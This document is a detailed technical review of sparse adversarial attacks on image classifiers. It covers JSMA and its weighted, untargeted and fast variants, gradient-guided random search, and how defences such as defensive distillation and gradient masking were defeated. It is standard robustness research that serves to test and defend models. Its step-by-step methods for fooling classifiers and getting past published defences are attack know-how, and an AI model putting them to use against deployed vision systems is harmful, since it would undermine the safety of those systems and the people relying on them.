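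The darkening attack finds one pair, pixels 1 and 2. With θ = −1 it turns both black, which gives logits of 0.6 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.7 for C. The attack succeeds, but it changes two pixels when darkening pixel 2 alone by 0.46 would be enough.

The map is a heuristic, and its conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful change. A label depends only on the differences between logits, while the map also depends on changes that all the logits share. For example, subtracting 1.5x₄ from each of the three logits doesn't change the label or probabilities of any image. But it changes the sums for pixels 3 and 4 to a = 2.5 and b = −1, so the brightening attack now selects them, turns both white and reaches C.

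The map also gives every other class equal weight, however unlikely the class is. Carlini and Wagner point out that it rejects a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the pixel also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though the second increase would hardly affect the result. The map can also accept a pixel it should reject. Suppose the source class has a probability of 0.9 and the target 0.1, and brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 1, raises the source's by 5 and lowers that of a third, nearly impossible class by 10. The pixel passes both conditions, although the target's probability falls.

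If the attacker uses softmax outputs instead of logits, the two conditions become one. The probabilities sum to one, so b is always −a and the score is a². The best pair is then the two pixels with the largest derivatives of the target's probability. In the example, these are pixels 3 and 4, and brightening them works.

### The 2015 experiments

Papernot and colleagues attacked a LeNet digit classifier that had 99.41% accuracy on the MNIST test set. They began with one image of each digit and no limit on the number of pixels they could change. With either method, brightening pixels or darkening them, they made the network misclassify each image as each of the nine other digits, succeeding in all 90 attempts.

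The main experiment used 10,000 images each from the training, validation and test sets, with nine targets per image, for 270,000 attempts. The attack set θ to +1, which turns each selected pixel fully white, because smaller or negative values required changes to more pixels. The limit Υ was 14.5% of the pixels. The attack changes two pixels per round, so it could run for at most 56 rounds and change 112 pixels.

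The attack reached the chosen class in 97.10% of attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second. Raising the limit on changed pixels further did not increase the success rate much.

In a smaller test with 9,000 attempts, darkening pixels succeeded only 64.7% of the time, with an average of 3.62% of pixels changed. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels removes information the network needs to recognise the target class. The success rate may also be lower because most of an MNIST image is already black, which leaves few pixels to darken.

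### Easy and hard pairs of digits

Success varied with the source digit and the target. The attack worked best when it started from a 1, 7 or 9 and worst from a 0, 2 or 8. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy, while 1 and 7 were very hard. This pattern fits an attack that can only add white, since most other digits already have too many strokes to become a 1 or a 7. Pairs with low success rates also needed the most changed pixels. Papernot and colleagues tracked the probabilities during the attack and found that the hard pairs needed more changes to leave the source class, but about as many as other pairs to then reach the target.

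To combine success rate and distortion in one number, they defined the hardness of a pair. They ran the attack with nine limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, and recorded the success rate τ and the average distortion ε for each. Hardness is the area under the curve of ε against τ:

```
H(s, t) = sum over k of (τ_(k+1) − τ_k) × (ε_(k+1) + ε_k) / 2
```

Suppose three limits give success rates of 20%, 70% and 90%, with average distortions of 1%, 3% and 4%. The hardness is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.7. The measure covers only success rates that the attack reached, so it can make a harder pair look easier. For example, a pair whose success rate rises only from 10% to 20%, at distortions of 4% and 5%, gets a hardness of 0.45. This matters little if nearly every attempt eventually succeeds, as with the larger limits in this experiment, but it would make the measure misleading for a robust network.

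Hardness requires running the attack many times. Papernot and colleagues also wanted to predict it from an image before any attack, and proposed the adversarial distance:

```
A(x, t) = 1 − (share of entries in the first saliency map that are above zero)
```

The closer this distance is to 1, the fewer pixels (or pairs of pixels, in the version they used) the attack can start with. They averaged the distance over 1,000 images and found that it varied across the 90 pairs of digits much as hardness did, though they compared the two only by eye. They suggest measuring a network's robustness by the smallest distance over all images and targets.

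The map's errors carry over to the adversarial distance, which also doesn't depend on the size of the scores or the gap between the logits. In the four-pixel example, the brightening map for C is empty, so the adversarial distance is 1, the highest possible value, even though changing one pixel is enough to reach C.

### Could people still read the digits?

An attack that changes 112 pixels might make people, as well as the classifier, misread a digit. To test this, Papernot and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether each picture was a digit and, if so, which one. They report 349 participants, but their three groups add up to 461, so some people may have been in more than one group.

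| Images | Participants | Seen as a digit | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 unaltered | 74 | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| altered, up to 14.29% of pixels | 184 in both rows | 95% | 90% |
| altered, more than 14.29% of pixels | | not reported | 71% |

The threshold of 14.29% is 112 pixels, the most that the main experiment allowed the attack to change. Nearly all the successful adversarial examples were therefore within the range that people could still read fairly well, and the average one had only 32 changed pixels.

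A third group of 203 participants saw 5,355 images with different values of θ. They read 95% of the digits correctly overall, but only about 90% when θ was +1 or −1. With θ between −0.7 and 0.7, they did about as well as the first group on unaltered digits. Making smaller changes to each pixel therefore keeps the digits more readable, but the attacker has to change more pixels.

Participants in the study were asked to read the digits, not whether they could see the perturbation. Someone can read a 4 correctly while seeing 32 stray white dots around it. The results therefore support the claim that people still recognise the content, as the definition of an adversarial example requires, but not Papernot and colleagues' conclusion that people cannot perceive the perturbation.

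### How close to the minimum does it get?

A success rate of 97% shows that changing the selected pixels works, but the attack may have changed more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner compared JSMA with their own L0 attack, which starts by allowing every pixel to change and then excludes the least useful ones. They used 1,000 test images from each dataset and set no limit on the number of changes. The table gives the average number of changes for the easiest target, a random one and the hardest.

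| Attack | MNIST: easiest | random | hardest | CIFAR-10: easiest | random | hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA, softmax | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |
| JSMA, logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |

Every attack succeeded on every image, except the logit version of JSMA, which reached the hardest MNIST target for 98% of images. JSMA changed two to ten times as many pixels as necessary, and the excess was generally larger for harder targets. The MNIST figures are the safer comparison, because changes to colour images can be counted in either pixels or colour values.

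For a random target on MNIST, the JSMA averages are also higher than the 32 pixels reported in 2015 across all nine targets. The two evaluations used different networks and different rules for counting success. An attempt that needed 180 pixels counted as a failure in 2015 and didn't enter the average, while here it counts as a success and raises the average.

When Papernot's group ran JSMA on a blank image, some of the outputs looked like the target digits, which the group took as a sign that saliency maps find the features of a class. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attack, and none of the results was recognisable. The resemblance apparently arose because JSMA changed more pixels than were needed for the network to output the target class.

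### Weighting the classes by probability

In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) address the attack's equal weighting of the non-target classes. They give the example of a network that assigns four classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.49, 0.01 and 0, with the second as the target. The last class can't become any less likely, so changing a pixel to lower its logit achieves nothing, and an attacker should mainly try to lower the first class's logit.

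Their weighted version, WJSMA, multiplies each class's derivative by the class's probability before adding them up to get b. The weights come from the derivative of the logarithm of the target's probability:

```
(1 − p_t) × (derivative of Z_t) − sum over k ≠ t of p_k × (derivative of Z_k)
```

When a is positive, the first term raises the target's probability, and when the weighted b is negative, the second term raises it too. A small change to any pixel that meets both conditions therefore raises the target's probability. The original conditions do not guarantee this. The weighted conditions still reject useful pixels, and in the four-pixel example they allow no pair to be brightened.

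A second version, TJSMA, also multiplies each pixel's derivatives by 1 − x_i, which is how much brighter the pixel can get. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, so even a large derivative there is of little use.

Combey and colleagues tested the three versions on every wrong class for all correctly classified test images, again with at most 56 rounds.

| Attack | MNIST: success | values changed | CIFAR-10: success | values changed |
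|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| WJSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| TJSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

The weights take almost no computation, and the weighted attacks need fewer rounds, so they are faster. JSMA took 3,964 seconds to attack 1,000 MNIST images one at a time, and TJSMA took 2,797.

In Combey and colleagues' tests, the original JSMA succeeded only 87.3% of the time on a LeNet digit classifier, compared with 97.1% on another LeNet in 2015. They attribute the drop to their network being better, and JSMA's success rate was 96.7% on a second, slightly worse network. But the 2015 network had nearly the same test accuracy as their main one, 99.41% compared with 99.49%. Training accuracy fits the results better. It was 98.93% for the 2015 network, 99.34% for the second network and 99.98% for the main one. Three networks are too few to settle the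 cause, but JSMA's success rate can fall by about ten points between classifiers that perform almost equally well on ordinary images.

Adding adversarial examples to the training data makes the attack harder, but doesn't stop it. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 of them to the MNIST training set, which reduced JSMA's success rate by 7.2% and increased the average distortion by 37.5%. When Combey and colleagues added 20,000, JSMA's success rate fell from 87.3% to 77.9%, but TJSMA still succeeded 85.1% of the time on the retrained network.

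### Untargeted and maximal versions

The simplest way to run JSMA as an untargeted attack is to pick a target at random and accept any wrong label. *SparseFool* (2018) used this version as a baseline for a newer attack, also called SparseFool, that changes few pixels. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) later found that SparseFool's perturbations were 2.9 times sparser than JSMA's on MNIST and 2.4 times sparser on CIFAR-10, and that SparseFool ran 4.7 and 15.5 times faster, respectively.

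If that evaluation used the same baseline, the comparison puts JSMA at a disadvantage, because JSMA had to reach a random target instead of the easiest wrong class. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST results, the logit version changed 56 pixels for a random target, 2.8 times the 20 it changed for the easiest. The choice of target could therefore account for much of SparseFool's advantage in sparsity in that evaluation.

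Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, remove the need to choose a target class. Their untargeted version computes a and b for the true class and swaps the two maps. When brightening pixels, it uses the darkening map's conditions, so it looks for pixels whose brightening lowers the true class's logit and raises the sum of the others. Their maximal version also removes the need to choose between brightening and darkening. In each round, it scores every pair of pixels for every class in both directions and makes the change with the highest score.

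The four-pixel example shows why the extra options can help. For the true class A, the a's are (2, 1, 0, 0) and the b's are (0, 0, 4, 2). Brightening requires a pair with a negative a, and darkening requires one with a negative b. No such pair exists, so the untargeted version fails in both directions, even though darkening pixel 1 by just over 0.3 is enough to change the label. The maximal version also tries C as a target, selects pixels 1 and 2, and succeeds.

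Wiyatno and Xu compared the versions on all the test images that their networks classified correctly. For the targeted attack, they tried every wrong class and kept the one that took the fewest rounds. The next table gives the average number of values changed in attacks on their undefended networks, where at least 99.9% of attempts succeeded. The first two rows are for brightening.

| Version | MNIST: softmax | logits | CIFAR-10: softmax | logits |
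|---|---|---|---|---|
| targeted, easiest class | 17.9 | 52.0 | 15.5 | 42.2 |
| untargeted | 18.8 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 22.6 |
| maximal | 14.1 | 15.3 | 19.1 | 25.7 |

With softmax outputs, the three versions differ little. With logits, the targeted attack changed about twice as many values as the untargeted one, even with the easiest target. The true minimum distance is the same for the easiest target as for an untargeted attack, so this difference must come from the search. The equal weighting of unlikely classes probably contributes. For the same case on MNIST, with the same network architecture, Carlini and Wagner reported 20 rather than 52, so the implementation or the training run also matters a great deal.

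The two groups also disagree about defensive distillation, the defence from Papernot's group that makes a network's softmax outputs extremely confident. Carlini and Wagner report that both the softmax and logit versions of JSMA fail against it. Wiyatno and Xu found that the softmax versions succeeded on 0.1% of MNIST images and the logit versions on 98.7% to 100%.

Combey and colleagues added their weights to the untargeted and maximal versions of the attack and tested them on 1,000 images from GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

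| Attack | Success | Values changed | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| untargeted JSMA | 91.4% | 20.7 | 3,604 |
| untargeted TJSMA | 96.9% | 15.9 | 660 |
| maximal JSMA | 98.4% | 19.0 | 7,470 |
| maximal WJSMA | 99.4% | 15.5 | 6,302 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 97.8% | 13.6 | 260,751 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack still changed the fewest values, but it took three days, compared with eleven minutes for untargeted TJSMA. The slower attack is practical for an attacker with one image but may not be for someone testing a network on thousands.

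### What makes it slow

JSMA's computation has two parts, calculating the derivatives and searching over pairs. Two backward passes can provide the derivatives, although an implementation that computes the whole Jacobian needs one pass per class. The number of pairs depends only on the size of the image and grows with the square of that size.

| Images | Input values | Passes for the whole Jacobian | Pairs |
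|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 307,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 4.7 million |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 4.7 million |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1,000 | 11.3 billion |

Papernot and colleagues found that building the maps, rather than computing the derivatives, takes the most computation. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* also attributes the amount of computation to testing every possible pair in each round.

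Carlini and Wagner did not run JSMA on ImageNet for this reason. Their images had 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, and they estimate that searching over pairs would take 2³⁶ operations (about 69 billion) per round. They report that success "falls off dramatically" without this search, so they list JSMA's success rate on ImageNet as 0%, although they never tested it there. For the softmax version, the search is unnecessary in principle, because the best pair is always the two pixels with the largest derivatives, which can be found by sorting.

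In *Adversarial-Playground*, Norton and Qi (2017) wanted JSMA to run fast enough for an interactive website. They ranked the pixels by the target's derivative and searched only pairs with at least one pixel from a shortlist at the top of the ranking. On MNIST, the attack succeeded about as often as the full search and ran almost twice as fast. A shortlist of a fifth of the pixels still leaves 36% of the pairs, which helps explain the modest gain. With a shortlist of fixed length, the number of pairs would grow only in proportion to the number of pixels, so the savings should be much larger for big images.

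### FastJSMA

*FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) eliminated both the pixel pairs and the full Jacobian, which made an untargeted saliency attack possible on ImageNet. The attack computes two gradients of a loss between the network's output and an invented label. For the "suppression" gradient, the label is the output with 1 subtracted from the original class and √N added to one candidate class, where N is the number of classes. For the "excitation" gradient, it is the output with 1 subtracted from the original class and 1 added to every other class.

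Each gradient is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows and takes one backward pass to compute. The attack rescales the two gradients and adds them, giving the suppression gradient N times the weight of the other. It then changes the pixels with the highest totals, one at a time. If one candidate class doesn't lead to an error, the attack tries the next most probable class, up to ten on CIFAR-10.

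Gao and colleagues allowed each attack to change 8 pixels of a CIFAR image (0.78%) and 196 pixels of an ImageNet image (0.39%). They included a baseline that picks the pixels at random. All the networks were ResNet18, a small convolutional network. The times are averages per image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: success | time in µs | CIFAR-100: success | time in µs | ImageNet: success | time in µs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
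| random pixels | 7.55% | 3 | 15.31% | 3 | 2.97% | 8 |
| untargeted JSMA | 43.79% | 11,769 | 43.87% | 61,166 | – | – |
| WJSMA | 51.56% | 8,641 | 49.78% | 51,065 | – | – |
| FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 | 45.30% | 751 | 54.89% | 7,908 |

FastJSMA matched the original attack's success rate while taking only 2.9% as long on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% as long on CIFAR-100. Choosing pixels by saliency raised the success rate above the random baseline by about 36 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 30 on CIFAR-100. The 2015 experiment had no such baseline, so we can't tell how much the map contributed to its 97.10% success rate, although random white pixels would rarely make the classifier output one particular digit.

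The success rates are much lower than in most earlier tests because the budget is only 8 pixels. FastJSMA's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 26.0% with 2 pixels and 69.5% with 50. WJSMA's lead of more than seven points on CIFAR-10 shows that the faster attack misses some misclassifications that are possible within the same budget.

Gao and colleagues give the running time of JSMA as M² × N, where M is the number of pixels and N is the number of classes, and at one point attribute all of it to the Jacobian. This multiplies two amounts of work that should be added. The Jacobian has M × N entries, and the search covers about M²/2 pairs, using sums over the classes that the attacker computes only once. Their timings fit a sum better. JSMA took 5.2 times as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, which has images of the same size but a tenth as many classes. If one part of the time is fixed and the rest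 grows with the number of classes, the growing part accounts for about 47% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 90% on CIFAR-100. Most of the slowdown on CIFAR-100 probably comes from computing derivatives class by class, which the two-pass method avoids.

The original JSMA and WJSMA ran out of memory on ImageNet, more likely because of the pair scores than the Jacobian. The graphics card had 24 gigabytes of memory. A full table of pair scores for 150,528 values would take about 90 gigabytes at four bytes per score, while the whole Jacobian of one image takes 0.6 gigabytes.

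To see what each gradient contributed, Gao and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with only one of them:

| Gradient | Success |
|---|---|
| both | 43.98% |
| suppression only | 35.75% |
| excitation only | 30.66% |

They conclude that lowering the original class matters more than raising the alternatives. But the experiment doesn't separate these effects, because both gradients lower the original class and raise alternatives. With ten classes, the suppression gradient lowers the original class by 1 and raises a candidate by √10, or about 3.2, so it mostly raises the candidate. The result could equally mean that aiming at one promising class works better than raising all nine alternatives at once.

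The comparison also leaves out stronger attacks that change few pixels, such as sparse-AutoAttack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) calls sparse-AutoAttack the current standard for evaluation and lists JSMA among the first greedy saliency methods.

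## When does a saliency score predict the effect of changing a pixel?

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but an attack limited to a few pixels usually changes each one by a large amount. JSMA, for example, ranks pixels by their derivatives and then turns the chosen pixels fully white. The ranking is only useful if the derivatives stay roughly the same as the pixels change.

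Suppose the margin depends on the change d to one greyscale pixel like this:

```
margin = 0.3 − 0.5d + 0.8d²
```

The derivative at d = 0 is −0.5, so brightening the pixel looks useful. Brightening it by 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.042, close to the predicted 0.05. For an increase of 1, the predicted drop is 0.5, but the margin rises by 0.3.

### A bound on the error

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives an upper limit for this error. Let v be the change to a pixel's colour values, g the margin's gradient with respect to those values, and C the number of colour channels. Then

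```
| true change in the margin − g·v |  ≤  λC/2
```

The curvature constant λ is the most that g can change per unit of change in the pixel. We can prove the bound by following the gradient along the straight line from the old colour to the new one. A fraction t of the way along, the gradient has changed by at most λt times the length of v. Multiplying this by the length of v and averaging over t from 0 to 1 shows that the total error is at most λ/2 times the squared length of v. No channel can change by more than 1, so the squared length is at most C. In the greyscale example, λ is 1.6 and C is 1, so the limit is 0.8, which equals the error for the full change.

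The limit shrinks with the square of the change. If each channel may change by only 8/255, it is about 1,000 times smaller than for a full change. (An L∞ attack changes all the pixels together, so its total error can still be large.)

The bound guarantees that a full change to a pixel helps the attacker if the predicted fall in the margin is greater than λC/2. In practice λ is unknown, and many networks are only piecewise smooth, so the bound shows why predictions can fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

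### Testing the predictions

The paper that gives the bound tested this on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and 5 ImageNet networks, using a search that changes a fixed number of pixels. It stopped the search before step 1,000 and examined 64 images per network that the network still classified correctly. For each unchanged pixel, it predicted the effect of adding that pixel to the perturbation, then ran the network to get the true effect. It did the same for restoring each changed pixel to its original colour.

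Each of an added pixel's three colour channels was set to 0 or 1, and the sign of the gradient determined which of the eight possible colours to use. The table gives the correlations between predicted and true effects, and how often the sign gave the best colour. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Networks | Adding: size of effect | Adding: ranking | Restoring: ranking | Best colour |
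|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine robust | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 26–36% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, two trained on sparse attacks | −0.29, −0.13 | −0.24, −0.17 | −0.15, −0.14 | 13%, 11% |
| ImageNet, four robust | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 15–23% |
| ImageNet, standard | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 | 21% |

The predicted size of an effect is a poor guide on every network and misleading on some. Ranking the pixels to restore works much better on ImageNet. The predicted sign is also fairly useful on most networks, perhaps because picking a colour takes only three signs, while picking a location means comparing thousands of pixels, each with its own error.

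Changing the pixels with the highest saliency scores can work worse than changing low-ranked ones. On two robust ImageNet networks, changing a pixel from the top 0.1% of those still unchanged was predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05 on average. On one of these networks, changing a pixel from the bottom 90% raised it by only 0.003. The researchers conclude that the pixels with the largest gradients are also the most non-linear. On two robust CIFAR-10 networks, changing the top pixels did lower the margin, but only by about a sixth of the predicted amount on one network and a fifth on the other.

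These figures probably understate how useful a saliency map is at the start of an attack, because the attacks had already run for hundreds of steps without success and used many of the helpful pixels. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, swaps guided by the gradient succeeded 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as random ones before step 100, but only 2.1 to 4.6 times as often before step 1,000. On three robust ImageNet networks, the ratio fell from 1.2–2.2 to 0.5–0.8, so random swaps had become more successful than guided ones. An early advantage would also fit FastJSMA's large lead over randomly chosen pixels.

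### How sparse attacks use the gradient

In every attack with a pixel budget, the attacker has to decide which pixels to change and what colours to give them. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes such attacks as local searches, with one rule for proposing a change and another for deciding whether to keep it. The second rule adds a check to the two steps of sensitivity estimation and perturbation selection.

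Sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD) gives every pixel a continuous score for whether to include it, then takes gradient steps on both the scores and the colours. It keeps every change, even one that makes the attack worse, and picks new pixels if progress stalls. Its two versions process the gradient differently.

Sparse-RS doesn't use gradients. It swaps some of the changed pixels for random others, gives the new ones random extreme colours, and keeps the swap only if the loss improves.

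GreedyPixel ranks pixels by their saliency in the original image and sets them one at a time in that order, without revising the order. σ-zero minimises a smooth approximation of the number of changed values instead of using a fixed budget.

Sparse-AutoAttack runs both versions of sPGD and then Sparse-RS, and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

A simplified calculation shows why checking each change matters. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful. The attacker may change 20 pixels, and the attack succeeds if at least 10 of them are helpful. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that keeps every proposal succeeds about once in 70 million steps. An attack that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average.

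The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), combines this check with gradient-based proposals:

1. Start with random colours at k random pixels, where k is the budget.
2. Compute the gradient, and use it to score the unchanged pixels for adding and the changed ones for restoring.
3. Draw pixels to swap at random, favouring those with better scores.
4. Give each new pixel the extreme colour indicated by the gradient's signs.
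5. Run the network on the result and keep the swap only if the loss improves.
6. Don't propose the same pixel again until the search accepts a swap.

The probability of drawing a pixel in step 3 is proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the pixel's score exceeds the average. T is 4 for adding pixels and 1 for restoring them, because the ranking for restoring is more reliable. The search is therefore 1.6 times as likely to draw a pixel with z = 2 as an average one when adding, and 7.4 times as likely when restoring.

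Following the ranking for adding pixels more closely made the attack less effective on ImageNet. Two robust networks still classified 13.0% and 11.0% of images correctly when T was set to 1 for adding, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% when it was set to 4. A few pixels had such extreme scores that the search kept proposing them.

### Results of the comparison

The table gives robust accuracy on some of the networks after 10,000 steps, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The sPGD column shows the better of its two versions. sAT and sTRADES are the two networks from the earlier table that were trained on sparse attacks, specifically sPGD.

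| Network | Pixels | sPGD | Sparse-RS | σ-zero | GreedyPixel | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 26.7 | 61.1 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-robust | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 23.3 | 49.3 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2-robust | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 26.9 | 58.4 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 78.4 | 73.5 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 85.8 | 83.3 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
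| ImageNet, standard | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 42.2 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, robust transformer | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 37.2 | 58.6 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

In 17 of the 18 main comparisons, GRS did at least as well as the best member of sparse-AutoAttack, and either beat the full set or came within one percentage point of it. It was significantly stronger than the full set in eight comparisons. A step of GRS takes about as much computation as a step of sPGD, and on CIFAR-10 GRS ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than the three members of sparse-AutoAttack together.

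Relying on gradients alone can overstate a network's robustness. For the sAT network, sPGD alone would give a robust accuracy of 75%, although random search reduces it to 35%.

GreedyPixel depends most on the original saliency map, and it did worst on most of the networks. It was also handicapped because the researchers restricted it to the top k pixels in its ranking, so every mistake in the ranking used up part of the budget. σ-zero was at a disadvantage too, because it minimises the number of changed colour values, while the test counted changed pixels.

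The reliability measurements predict fairly well which kind of attack will be more successful. On the 12 CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation for ranking pixels to restore was at least 0.36 wherever sPGD beat Sparse-RS and at most 0.25 wherever sPGD lost.

The researchers changed one part of GRS at a time to find out which parts matter. The rows for colours, uniform choice and no gradient come from tests of an earlier version on five CIFAR-10 settings. That version performs as well as the later one on CIFAR-10.

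| Change to the attack | Increase in robust accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| keep every proposed swap | 9.1 to 29.2 |
| use random extreme colours | 0.9 to 2.5 |
| choose pixels uniformly at random | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| allow repeated proposals | up to 4.0 |
| don't use the gradient at all | 1.3 to 5.9 |

Checking each swap against the true loss matters far more than using the gradient. The gradient may contribute even less than it appears to in the last row, because the comparison gives both searches the same number of steps. According to the paper, a step without a gradient takes a third of the computation, so a random search could take three times as many steps for the same computation.

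The Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble is still useful alongside GRS. It was significantly stronger than GRS on the L2-robust network in the table and on the standard ImageNet network with a budget of 100 pixels. On the robust transformer, combining the two attacks lowered robust accuracy to 23.4%, less than either achieved alone. The researchers acknowledge that they chose three of the settings by comparing nine variants on two ImageNet networks, and that GRS can't replace a black-box attack because it needs gradients. They couldn't explain why GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on sTRADES, where none of their measurements favoured the gradient.

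### Defensive distillation

On sAT and sTRADES, the gradient misleads the attacker. Defensive distillation, the defence that Papernot's group proposed along with the two-step framework, makes the gradient almost vanish. It uses a softmax with an extra setting T, called the temperature:

```
probability of class i = e^(Z_i/T) / sum over k of e^(Z_k/T)
```

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a network at a high temperature and uses its probabilities to relabel the training images. A badly written 7, for instance, might get the label "60% 7, 40% 1". The defender then trains a second network of the same design on these labels, at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when using the second network.

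For fixed logits, raising the temperature T makes the derivatives of the probabilities smaller. Papernot and colleagues expected the trained weights to keep the model less sensitive after T was set back to 1, though they wrote that this needed further formal analysis. They tested the defence by running JSMA on 100 images from each dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong classes and changing at most 112 values per attack.

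| Temperature in training | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| no distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and colleagues also reported that it shrank the gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰. At a distillation temperature of T = 100, the average gradient entry was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undefended network. They computed with 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸, so many of these gradients probably rounded to zero.

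### Why distillation seemed to work

Carlini and Wagner found that distillation had made the network's logits larger rather than making the network less sensitive. During training, the softmax divides the logits by T, so the network learns logits about T times as large. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100. When T is set back to 1, these large logits make the softmax give one class nearly all the probability.

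In the four-pixel example with classes A, B and C, multiplying the logits by 100 shrinks the derivative of A's probability with respect to pixel 1 from 0.50 to about 2 × 10⁻²⁴. Darkening the pixel by just over 0.3 still changes the label to B.

An attacker can avoid the problem by measuring sensitivity at the logits, or by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks use a margin loss on the logits, and they succeeded on every image, with and without distillation. The table gives the average size of their perturbations for random targets.

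| Norm | MNIST: ordinary | distilled | CIFAR-10: ordinary | distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They conclude that distillation adds "almost no value". That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 distillation raised the L2 and L∞ distances by around 80%. The perturbations were still small, and the defence didn't stop any of the attacks.

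Papernot and colleagues had estimated a much bigger improvement, with the average share of pixels an attacker had to change on MNIST rising from 1.55% to 13.79% at T = 20. They used JSMA to estimate this minimum, so the figure mostly reflects JSMA's difficulties. For the easiest target, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to change 8.5 pixels on the ordinary network and 10 on the distilled one, or 1.1% and 1.3% of the image.

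Why the logit version of JSMA would fail is less clear. Larger logits alone can't be the reason, because multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every pair's score by 10,000 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Wiyatno and Xu's success with the logit version fits this result better than it fits Carlini and Wagner's explanation, which is that the method gives unlikely classes too much weight and larger logits magnify this flaw. Carlini and Wagner also found that dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and they could not explain why.

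### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a model has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help an attacker find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences proposed against white-box attacks in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The table shows four of the seven.

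| Defence | What it does | Dataset | Accuracy under attack: reported | new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | turns each pixel value into a row of 0s and 1s | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | resizes and pads the image at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
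| PixelDefend | moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 doesn't change the code, so the derivative is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the defended network as usual, but replaced the encoding with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. This approximate gradient was enough to reduce accuracy to 30%. A network trained adversarially without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy, so adding the encoding made the network less robust.

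When a defence randomly changes the image or the network, one gradient describes the network's response for only one random version, so the attacker averages gradients over several versions. Averaging ten was enough against a defence that randomly switches off neurons.

Some defences pass the image through many rounds of computation, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. An attacker can differentiate a simpler approximation of that computation, as Athalye and colleagues did for PixelDefend, or search over different variables.

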